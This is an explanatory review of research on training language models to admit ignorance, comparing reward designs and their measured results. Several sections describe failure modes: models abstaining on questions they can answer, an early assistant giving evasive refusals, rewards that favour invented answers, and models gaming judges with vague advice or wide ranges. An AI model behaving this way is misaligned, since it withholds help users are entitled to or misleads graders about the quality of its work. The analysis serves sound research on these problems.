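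Few people want a table of probabilities when they ask about a bridge, but a reply in words can give them most of the benefit. For example, the reply could be "Probably 1927, but check the county register before you put it on anything permanent," which gives casual readers the date first so they can skip the rest.

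## Can training reward the content of an admission?

Training can reward the content of an admission, but most attempts so far reward a model only for saying what a question lacks. Rewards based on what a reader learns can also favor a narrowed answer. None of the main methods has yet trained a model to suggest checks, and one common reward pushes a model to guess whenever it doesn't know a fact.

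### Training on self-written explanations

Many early methods trained models to abstain with a stock phrase. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024), Deng, Zhao and colleagues instead trained two small models to explain why a question has no answer. One of their questions is which animal is at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. The ornament is a fruit, so a useful reply corrects the false premise.

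The method covered four kinds of question: incomplete ones, ones about the future, ones with a false premise and ambiguous ones. People wrote only 20 pairs of examples, each with an unanswerable question and an answerable version of it. The model produced the rest of the training data itself:

1. It rewrote an ordinary question to make it unanswerable, using the pairs as a guide. In one pair, "What is the boiling point of water?" becomes "What is the boiling point of wood?"
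2. It wrote a reply to the new question. The prompt told it what kind of fault the question had and asked it to explain the fault and, if useful, ask the user for more information.
3. It compared the new question and reply with the original question and answer, and scored how much they differed from 0 to 100. Only pairs that scored above 80 stayed in the training data.
4. It trained on the remaining replies.

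Deng and colleagues ran three rounds, starting each one with the newly trained model.

The second step works because explaining a fault is easier than spotting it. The third step avoids a similar difficulty by using a comparison instead of having the model rate its replies directly. When the researchers tried direct ratings, training on the best-rated replies did little to help the model detect unanswerable questions, probably because it often couldn't tell which questions were unanswerable. A comparison makes failed rewrites easier to catch. For example, one rewritten question asked whom Marion Bartoli beat at Wimbledon but still mentioned that she had beaten Sabine Lisicki there, so the answer hadn't changed and the rewrite scored 0. But the comparison doesn't test whether an explanation is correct.

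Human graders then gave replies from 0 to 2 points for honesty, comprehensibility and helpfulness. By comprehensibility, Deng and colleagues meant how well the model seemed to understand the question. The average scores for Vicuna, one of the two models, were:

| Method | Honesty | Comprehensibility | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Prompt to say if the question is unanswerable, and why | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
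| Training on its own explanations | 1.38 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

The prompt made Vicuna more honest but hardly more helpful, while training improved both. Helpfulness rose most on incomplete questions, from 0.10 to 1.30. It reached only 0.40 on ambiguous questions, perhaps because the ambiguous training examples were all puns.

The grading guidelines make these scores less convincing. Their example of a fully helpful reply is a long, confident prediction of how technology will change sport by 2040, so graders may have rewarded detail for its own sake. Their example of a completely honest reply says that the first living things to travel to the Moon were fruit flies and worms on Apollo 11, but Apollo 8 had taken three astronauts around the Moon seven months earlier.

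The method also applies only to questions that nobody could answer as asked. It doesn't teach a model what to add when the answer exists but the model never learned it.

### A reward for naming what is missing

A model that copies examples also copies their mistakes. Reinforcement learning can instead check each new reply, as long as a grader can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) built such a check in *Abstain-R1* and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

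In one of their questions, a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan x) = x, and the task is to find x² + y, but y is never defined. A model that answers "I don't know" and asks for y has identified the missing information. If it asks for some other detail instead, it has abstained correctly but for the wrong reason.

Training had two stages. The model first learned from 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had written for questions in mathematics, medicine, ethics and other subjects. For unanswerable questions, the example replies abstained and then named or asked for the missing information, which Liang and colleagues call a clarification. The second stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them altered to be unanswerable. Apart from a point for using the right format, the rewards were:

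| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or made-up answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong clarification or none | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with a correct clarification | −1 | 1 |

A small LLM judge marked a clarification correct if it matched a reference explanation of the main reason the problem had no answer. The final test used a stronger judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with human raters on 86 of 100 clarifications and tended to be stricter than they were.

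The test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions and six measures:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 49% | 57% |
| Answerable questions met with "I don't know" | 19% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the answerable questions it tried | 60% | 72% |
| Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | 9% | 68% |
| Unanswerable questions with a correct clarification | 1% | 55% |
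| Share of those abstentions with a correct clarification | 6% | 81% |

DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, abstained on only 52% of the unanswerable questions, less often than the trained model. When it did abstain, it clarified correctly more often, in 89% of cases.

The improvement varied by subject. In mathematics, the trained model correctly clarified 62% of unanswerable questions and almost never abstained on answerable ones. In general knowledge, where the questions are more like the one about the county bridge, it correctly clarified 44% of unanswerable questions, but it also said "I don't know" to 39% of answerable ones, up from 22% before training.

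### How much the reward for content adds

Liang and colleagues also tested versions of the model that lacked one part of the training. The last column below shows correct clarifications divided by abstentions, so it measures the content of the model's admissions rather than how often it made them.

| Version of the 3B model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Clarified correctly | Share of abstentions clarified correctly |
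|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 59.2% | 44.4% | 75% |
| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 13% |
| Both stages, no reward for clarifications | 64.5% | 50.2% | 78% |
| Both stages, with the reward (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 81% |
| More supervised examples, no reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 63.6% | 81% |

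Rewarding clarifications raised the share of abstentions that included a correct clarification from 78% to 81%, a difference small enough to be chance. It raised correct clarifications overall by 4.9 percentage points, but more than half of that gain came from the model abstaining more often. False admissions of ignorance also rose, from 17% to 20% of answerable questions.

The model learned what to say after abstaining mainly from supervised examples. Without the supervised stage, it learned to abstain about as often but seldom learned what to say next, although it received the same reward for saying it. With enough supervised examples and no reward, it matched Abstain-R1's 81%, but it got only 47% of answerable questions right, compared with Abstain-R1's 57%. Reinforcement learning was therefore useful mainly for keeping the model from abstaining on questions it could answer.

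The last column may understate the reward's effect, because a model that abstains more often probably has to explain harder gaps. The training judge was also very strict, rejecting 94 of the 153 clarifications that o4-mini accepted in a sample of mathematics problems. If it was equally strict during training, most good clarifications received a reward of 0.3, the same as useless ones, and the model might have improved more with a more accurate judge.

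Larger models may need less of this training. With five examples in its prompt, only one of them unanswerable, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training correctly clarified 60% of unanswerable questions, more than Abstain-R1 did.

### Why this reward still favours guessing

Abstain-R1's reward treats a question as answerable if it has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. The question about the bridge is answerable because the register lists the year as 1927. A model that admits it doesn't know the year and recommends checking the register scores −1, while one that invents 1931 scores 0. Training would therefore favour the invented date. "Sources differ" would also score 0, because only the words "I don't know" trigger the penalty.

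More generally, let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable and p the probability that the model's guess is right if it is answerable. Suppose its clarifications are right 81% of the time, so that abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.81, or about 0.87. Abstaining then has a higher expected score than guessing if

0.87u − (1 − u) > (1 − u)p

A model with no chance of guessing right should abstain only if u is above about 54%. If its guess has a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain only if u is above about 63%. In the bridge example, the model can be fairly sure that somebody recorded the year, so it should always guess.

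The penalty discourages the model from abstaining on answerable questions. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model answered "I don't know" to 36% of these questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 57% to 46%. A penalty also makes more sense in mathematics, where an answerable problem contains everything needed to solve it and a model that gives up may only need more reasoning, whereas reasoning can't recover a date the model never learned. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* has the same fault, because it also scores abstaining as −1 and a wrong answer as 0 on well-defined questions.

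One remedy is to measure what the model knows before deciding how to score it. If 20 attempts at the bridge question produce 20 different years, the trainer can reward an admission as if the question were unanswerable. *TIAR* (2026) already adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's attempts succeed, but it gives the same reward whatever else the reply contains. Combining that adjustment with a reward for content would remove the incentive to guess.

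### Asking and giving conditional answers

Abstain-R1 can earn full marks for asking what y is without working out x², which it could have done. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, use a finer scale that gives separate credit for an answer in terms of the missing quantity. Applied to the same problem, with invented replies, it gives:

| Reply | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|
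| "What is y?" | Asks for the missing detail | 1.0 |
| "x² is about 0.618, so the answer is 0.618 + y." | Conditional answer | 0.6 |
| "I can't answer, because y isn't defined." | Abstention | 0.3 |
| "Assuming y is 2, the answer is 2.618." | Stated assumption | −0.3 |
| "The answer is 2.618." | Silent invention | −1.0 |

The order of the top two categories is debatable, because someone who gets the conditional answer can finish the problem alone once they know y, while someone who gets only the question has to come back. A reply could easily do both, but the scale puts each reply in only one category.

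The penalty for stated assumptions is also too broad for ordinary questions. It would penalise OpenAI's approved reply about colleges in Rochester, which assumes the user means the city in New York. Assuming a number in a mathematics problem is different, because no value of y is much more likely than the others.

The reward formula depends only on the type of reply. A question about the wrong detail could therefore receive the full 1.0, unless the model that sorts the replies also compares the question with the known gap.

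Tong and colleagues trained three models, with about 30% of the problems altered to lack a premise. They compared the results with training that rewarded only right answers, and with training that also rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable problems. The scores below are for problems with a missing premise, where higher is better:

| Model | Right answers only | "I don't know" also rewarded | Finer scale |
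|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

Most of the improvement came from simply including unanswerable problems in training. The finer scale added between 2 and 8 points, but the comparison favours it because the test sorts replies into the same categories that the training rewarded. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing with an independent scoring method.

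Abstentions, the simplest behaviour, became common early in training. Questions and conditional answers increased more slowly and replaced some of the abstentions. A developer who stops training as soon as the model abstains reliably may therefore end up with a model that mostly abstains without asking a question or giving a conditional answer.

In a smaller experiment, raising the share of unanswerable problems from 30% to 50% improved admissions, increasing the missing-premise score from 43.8 to 53.2, but reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 90% to 82%.

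### Rewarding what a reader learns

The rewards so far require someone to decide in advance what a good admission contains. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 2 7B by rewarding paragraphs that helped a reader make good forecasts.

The researchers first taught the model to express doubt. It wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into one that gave a level of confidence for each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph included both names, with confidence levels that matched those percentages. The researchers then trained the first model on these merged paragraphs.

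The researchers then used reinforcement learning, asking the model for a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A reader model received the paragraph and the question, listed the possible answers it found, and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward, as it does in an exam with logarithmic scoring.

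The bridge example shows what such a reward can and can't encourage. Suppose the reader knows only that the bridge is at most 150 years old. They put 99% on any plainly stated claim and spread the other 1% over the remaining years. The last column is for a hypothetical reader who can also make one phone call and ends up 95% sure of the year in the register. Band and colleagues' reader could not make a call.

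| Reply | Reward if the reader can only read | Reward if the reader can make a call |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| "It opened between 1940 and 1958." | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| "I don't know." | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| "I don't know, but the highway department's register should list it." | −5.0 | −0.1 |
| "It opened between 1920 and 1938." | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| "I'm 60% sure it opened in 1927." | −0.5 | −0.5 |

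A true range closes 41% of the gap between "I don't know" and a perfect score of 0, the same credit the information-gain formula gives for this asker. A false range loses nearly as much as a false date. But the suggestion to call the highway department earns nothing from a reader who can't follow it, and a description of the evidence that would settle the question would also earn nothing.

The reader would need some changes even to handle ranges. Band and colleagues' version looks for named answers, so it may find none in "between 1920 and 1938". It is better suited to replies such as "probably the first band, possibly the second".

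They compared their model with one trained to state correct facts. Forecasts based on their model's paragraphs were much better calibrated and at least about as accurate, whether the readers were people or language models. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, neither of which appeared in the training data. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results don't show how much the paragraphs would help readers who could also use their own knowledge.

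A model that is well calibrated on average can still give misleading replies. The trained model's biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader would have been better off with "I don't know where he was born" than with two wrong countries.

Many of the model's statements of confidence were percentages. Words such as "probably" are harder to interpret, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measures how confident a reply sounds, using three language models in place of human readers.

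A score that rewards honest probabilities can still lead a model to answer only "Unknown", even when it has a weak lead that a reader could use. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a forecasting model with a quadratic score, and the model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. A correct guess with low confidence earned so little that the model largely gave up on hard questions. Adding a reward for accuracy cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

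#### Making the reader realistic

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a study of how much people learn from science news, had a problem with reader models that already knew the answers. Its readers answered six questions, read an article, and answered the same questions again without looking back at it. The gain was the rise in the share of right answers.

Language models were poor substitutes for these readers at first. With a plain prompt, a model got far more questions right than people did and never chose "I do not know". The researchers then had it write short notes on the article, answer from the notes alone, and give a probability for every option, including "I do not know". This brought its overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers close to people's, but it remained unreliable on individual questions.

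They used this simulated reader to select training articles for a news-writing model. People who read the trained model's articles then answered 88.1% of questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for articles from the strongest automated alternative. About half of that difference existed before people read the articles, and the difference in raw gain could be due to chance. A measure that adjusts for how much each reader had left to learn did show a clear improvement. The simulated reader poorly predicted the topics on which people would learn more.

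Soós and colleagues did not use their reader as a direct reward, and warn that a model trained that way might adapt to the reader's quirks. Their measure would also need to change before it could score admissions of ignorance, because it counts "I do not know" as wrong. A reply that persuades someone to drop a false date gets no credit unless it also supplies the true one.

### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

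A reader who has to answer immediately also gets no benefit from a clarifying question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, solve this by simulating the next few turns of the conversation before scoring a reply:

reward = average over simulated conversations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The length penalty is at most 1, and an LLM judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has a goal but doesn't state all of it at the start. The researchers tried looking one, two and three turns ahead and found that two gave a good balance between quality and cost.

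In one case, the user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored 0 on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher once the simulation included the user's response and the corrected program.

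The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did somewhat better than the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. Its accuracy in mathematics was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%, and 13% of its programs worked, compared with 11%.

On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%. The reward for engagement may have contributed to the unnecessary questions, because a judge can find a question engaging whether or not it is needed.

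In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were more satisfied and finished about 10% faster than those who used the original. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

This reward works if the user has the missing information. If the county has two bridges of the same name, the model asks which one the user means, the simulated user replies, and the model gives the year. The reward doesn't work if neither the model nor the simulated user knows the year and the user has nowhere to look it up. If the simulated user could search an archive, a reply that named the register would lead the user to the year, 1927, a turn or two later and earn the reward.

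*Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) uses a similar idea to train a model that writes notes for another model playing games. It compares several possible notes by how likely the other model is to choose the right actions over the next 40 steps when given each one. The notes serve as memory and aren't admissions of ignorance, but the method could credit an admission for a pointer that becomes useful only later.

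### Which contents still lack a trained example

The table shows which contents each method has trained or could reward. Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned a model to adjust its granularity, which covers only the first column.

| Method | Narrowed answer | Suggested check | Settling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Not a target | No | Trained to ask for details the user left out |
| Liang and colleagues | No | No | Trained to name what the question lacks |
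| Tong and colleagues | Trained to give conditional answers | No | Trained to ask for the missing premise |
| Band and colleagues | Trained to give possible answers with confidence | No, the reader can't look anything up | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Possible if it leads to the right result | Possible if the simulated user can search | Trained to ask for details the user has |

The table has no example of training a model to suggest checks. It has an example of training a model to name the evidence that would settle a question, but only for questions that leave out a needed detail, such as the value of y. None of these methods rewards a model for saying that a newspaper report would show when a bridge opened.

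The likely reason is that grading an admission requires a reference to compare it with. Someone who removes a premise from a problem knows exactly what is missing, and a trivia question comes with its answer. Grading a suggestion about where to check requires a record of where the answer can be found, which ordinary question sets don't include.

A collection of documents could supply that record. The trainer would pick questions whose answers are in the collection but which the model can't answer from memory. The model would see only a catalogue of the sources, and a simulated reader could open two or three of them after reading the model's reply. The reward would be how much better this reader's final answer is than that of a reader who got only "I don't know". To train the model to name the evidence that would settle a question, the trainer could include some documents that mention the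 bridge without dating it, so that the reader succeeds only if the reply specifies the right kind of document. Such training might not carry over to real archives, where no complete catalogue exists.

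## How can rewards for admitting ignorance produce evasive models?

Abstaining earns a guaranteed score while answering can lose points, so training can teach a model to abstain even on questions it could answer. The risk is greatest when the model gets most of its training questions wrong or the grader rejects right answers. Rewarding an admission for its content discourages a bare "I don't know", but the model can then earn the reward with vague advice or very wide ranges if the judge accepts them.

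### An early complaint

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an earlier assistant that was evasive about harmful requests rather than gaps in its knowledge. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers who rated the assistant's replies, because they had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

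Bai and colleagues noted that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. They set out to train one that always engaged with the user and explained why it refused unethical requests. Methods for training models to admit ignorance now mostly use automatic graders, but a grader that never marks down an empty reply gives the model an incentive to be evasive.

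### A fixed price for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with the ternary reward. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and an abstention scores 0, so the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

The training program doesn't have a figure for that chance, but it can compare several replies to the same question. An abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Suppose four of eight replies are abstentions. If three of the other four are right, the average is 0.25 and the program makes abstaining less likely. If only one is right, the average is −0.25 and the program makes abstaining more likely.

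When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions using retrieved documents, the method cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of questions so hard that almost no method answered them correctly, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The break-even column is calculated from the reward, and the share of right answers is calculated from the published scores.

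| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it again to +0.5 lost more right answers than it removed errors, which means the model could have answered many of the extra questions it declined.

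A faulty grader did far more damage than badly chosen reward values. When Wei and colleagues replaced their LLM judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right, probably because the checker rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only 60% of right answers, a model that is right 80% of the time is marked right only 48% of the time, and the ternary reward trains it to abstain.

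Training a model to copy examples of "I don't know" can also make it abstain on questions it could answer. In R-Tuning, an older method, the model tries each training question many times and learns to say "I don't know" to the ones it never gets right. After this training on factual questions, one model went from solving 83% of school mathematics problems to solving 2%, and it abstained on 91%. The model trained with TruthRL solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

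### Prices that vary with difficulty

A model's knowledge differs from question to question, so a trainer might reward abstaining more on hard questions than on easy ones. Wei and colleagues tried this by first measuring which questions the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts, then giving +1 for abstaining on those questions. The score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the measurements went out of date as the model learned.

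*TIAR*, from May 2026, measures difficulty during training instead. It adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for each abstention, where p is the share of replies attempting the question that get it right. Abstaining therefore gets a bonus of 0.5 when one attempt in four is right, and a penalty of 0.5 when three in four are.

The adjustment comes after the program compares each reply with the group's average. Putting it into the reward would raise the average on hard questions, which would weaken the credit for a rare right answer. An early version that did this lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%.

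TIAR doesn't move the ternary reward's threshold, because its bonus also becomes a penalty at one half. It only pushes harder in the same direction, which may be why the gains were small. On AbstentionBench, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on only 17 of 31 question sets, and each result came from a single training run. A weaker version of the adjustment did worse than both the full version and no adjustment, which also suggests that chance played a part.

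In July 2026, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, introduced AWA-RL for models that search the web or a database before answering. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The base reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where p is the model's success rate on that question before this training, with a minimum of 5%, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less rewarding. With γ at 0.2, the researchers' preferred value, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Before any further adjustment, answering pays better once the success rate is above about 25%.

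AWA-RL also tracks the overall abstention rate. The program lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than its success rates predict, down to −1 if every reply is an abstention, and raises the reward if the model abstains too rarely.

The table gives averages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions that need several searches. The model had first learned to search from 5,000 examples produced by a stronger model.

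| Reward for abstaining | Questions answered correctly | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL made the answers more reliable while losing fewer right answers than the fixed reward did. The difference was much larger for a model that had not seen the search examples. With a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, that model abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. A perfectly rational model would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%, but this one could get 0.05 immediately, whereas getting 1 for a correct answer required it to learn to search first. With AWA-RL, it abstained on 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly.

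### How a model can stop answering altogether

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains how training can make a model abstain on questions it can answer. The paper studies a reward scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a chosen penalty for an error.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of its training questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. The average scores for answering are:

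| Questions | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Hard half | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| All questions | 0.10 | −1.48 |

With the larger penalty, the best policy is to answer the easy half and abstain on the rest. But the model uses the same parameters for all the questions, so an update that makes it less willing to answer hard questions can have the same effect on easy ones. Since answering the hard questions loses far more points than answering the easy ones gains, training pushes the model towards abstaining overall.

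A model that abstains on nearly everything has little to learn from. If it answers an easy question only 1% of the time, a group of eight replies has a 92% chance of being all abstentions. All eight then score 0, which is also the average, so training doesn't favor any of them. Discarding such groups and generating new ones doesn't help, because the expected progress per generated reply stays the same.

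Developers usually add a second force, called a KL anchor, that penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. One might expect this to restore the habit of answering, but it weakens at the same time. Let P be the chance of answering and v the internal score that sets it, so that P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−v). Then the two forces on v are

- from the reward: P(1 − P) × average gain from answering
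- from the anchor: P(1 − P) × anchor strength × (original v − current v)

The table applies this to an easy question where answering gains 0.45. The model originally answered 90% of the time, and the anchor strength is 0.01.

| Chance of answering | P(1 − P) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.0055 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.00067 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.000011 |

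Both forces still favour answering, but they are now too weak to have much effect. Meanwhile the average reward has risen from −1.48 to nearly 0, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

In the class of models Che and colleagues analyse, this collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer through a shared signal with a limited range, so that questions affect one another.
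- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

The problem is harder to correct because many training programs divide each reply's difference from the group's average score by the spread of scores in the group. If a group of eight has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the result for the wrong answer is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers become this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A penalty of 9, meant to make the model answer only when it is 90% sure, would then train it to answer when it is 51% sure.

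Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median chance of attempting an answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. All three runs gave this result. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, so those questions had caused the collapse.

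One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 more, and then recovered. After the recovery, the model's average chance of answering was still only 65%, so it sometimes declined questions it could answer.

The training questions were selected to meet the first condition, and the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. The collapse may be less likely when a model can phrase an abstention freely. Che and colleagues argue that TruthRL and TIAR avoided the collapse because their penalty was only 1 and their training questions probably didn't meet the first condition. This explanation fits Llama with retrieved documents, which had more right answers than wrong ones before training. It fits Qwen2.5-7B without documents less well, because that model started with more wrong answers than right ones but still answered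 about a third of questions after training.

### Scoring confidence instead of abstention

The proposed fix is to stop letting the model abstain during training, so that it can no longer earn a score by staying silent. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer's software withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model in this way. Their method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and takes off the squared error of the stated confidence:

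- right answer with confidence q: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer with confidence q: −q²

A model that is right with probability p does best by reporting p, which scores p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Other combinations can reward evasion, in which the model gives an answer it knows is wrong and truthfully reports 0% confidence. The table shows average scores when the model reports its confidence honestly.

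| Chance the answer is right | RLCR | Squared error alone | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, deliberately wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

With squared error alone, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any uncertain attempt. With the logarithmic score, it scores higher than an attempt that is right 60% of the time. RLCR avoids both problems but rewards improvement on very hard questions very little. Raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% increases the expected reward by only 0.01. Che and colleagues therefore count correctness twice, which makes the increase 0.11.

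On HotpotQA, where answers depend on several passages, a model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for one trained on correctness alone. RLCR reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other sets of questions, it reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, which is still large enough to make a fixed confidence threshold unreliable.

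Che and colleagues' version also improved the models they tested. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they didn't test whether the model could state it in words.

### Leaving the decision to a filter

Two studies from October 2026 test whether training a model to abstain adds much to a good filter. The two approaches are hard to compare because a model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower overall error rate than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, but it may be no better at deciding when to abstain.

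*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the same answer rate. Its own method, TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly. A separate program then estimates the confidence of each answer and withholds the least certain ones.

TAPS, using an estimator that reads the model's internal state, had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. But TAPS's threshold can be changed at any time, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining required new training and barely changed how often the model answered. In eight of nine settings, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 produced answer rates within five points of one another. Wei and colleagues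 had found a much larger effect, so a developer can't assume that adjusting the reward for abstaining will correct an evasive model.

TruthRL beat a filter applied to the original, untrained model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this was mainly because TruthRL had taught the model to answer better. Whether TruthRL or the strongest sampling-based filter chose which questions to decline, the original model got about 84% to 85% of them wrong.

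Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a trained filter on Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, although the training was short and used only 504 questions. With the filter, the model answered 31% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, whereas with a simpler confidence check it answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. On another question set, NQ-Open, the filter made so many mistakes that never answering would have scored higher. The filter was trained only on TriviaQA, so it needs testing on the kinds of questions it will be used on.

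A filter alone replaces a doubtful answer with a stock phrase. A developer could instead have the model write a useful admission whenever the filter withholds an answer, and could use a separate reward to train the model on what to say.

### Does shorter reasoning help?

Reasoning models often notice that a question lacks information but keep working on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to spot the gap. The paper's reward, SURE, gives credit for the right outcome and takes off points for the share of the reasoning that follows the first mention of missing information.

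One experiment compared three ways of training four small models: with SURE, with a reward for accuracy alone, and with a reward for accuracy plus a penalty for length. All three made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, so most of the improvement didn't depend on shorter reasoning. SURE's main benefit was efficiency, since it shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 3 points. The plain length penalty shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points. A penalty for length can encourage evasion because giving up takes fewer words than solving a problem, though these results don't show whether the drop in accuracy came from giving up or from hasty answers.

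A model could also have gamed SURE by delaying its first mention of the missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention came at about the same point as before, or earlier.

### Vague content that satisfies a judge

A model that gets more credit for a useful admission than for a bare abstention can try to earn it with content that merely looks useful. For the county bridge, it might write:

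| Reply | Why a judge might accept it | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| "Historical records can be incomplete or inaccurate." | It expresses uncertainty | It is true of almost any bridge |
| "It opened between 1880 and 2000." | The range contains 1927 | The asker could have guessed as much |
| "Consult local archives or a qualified historian." | It suggests a check | It names no office or document |

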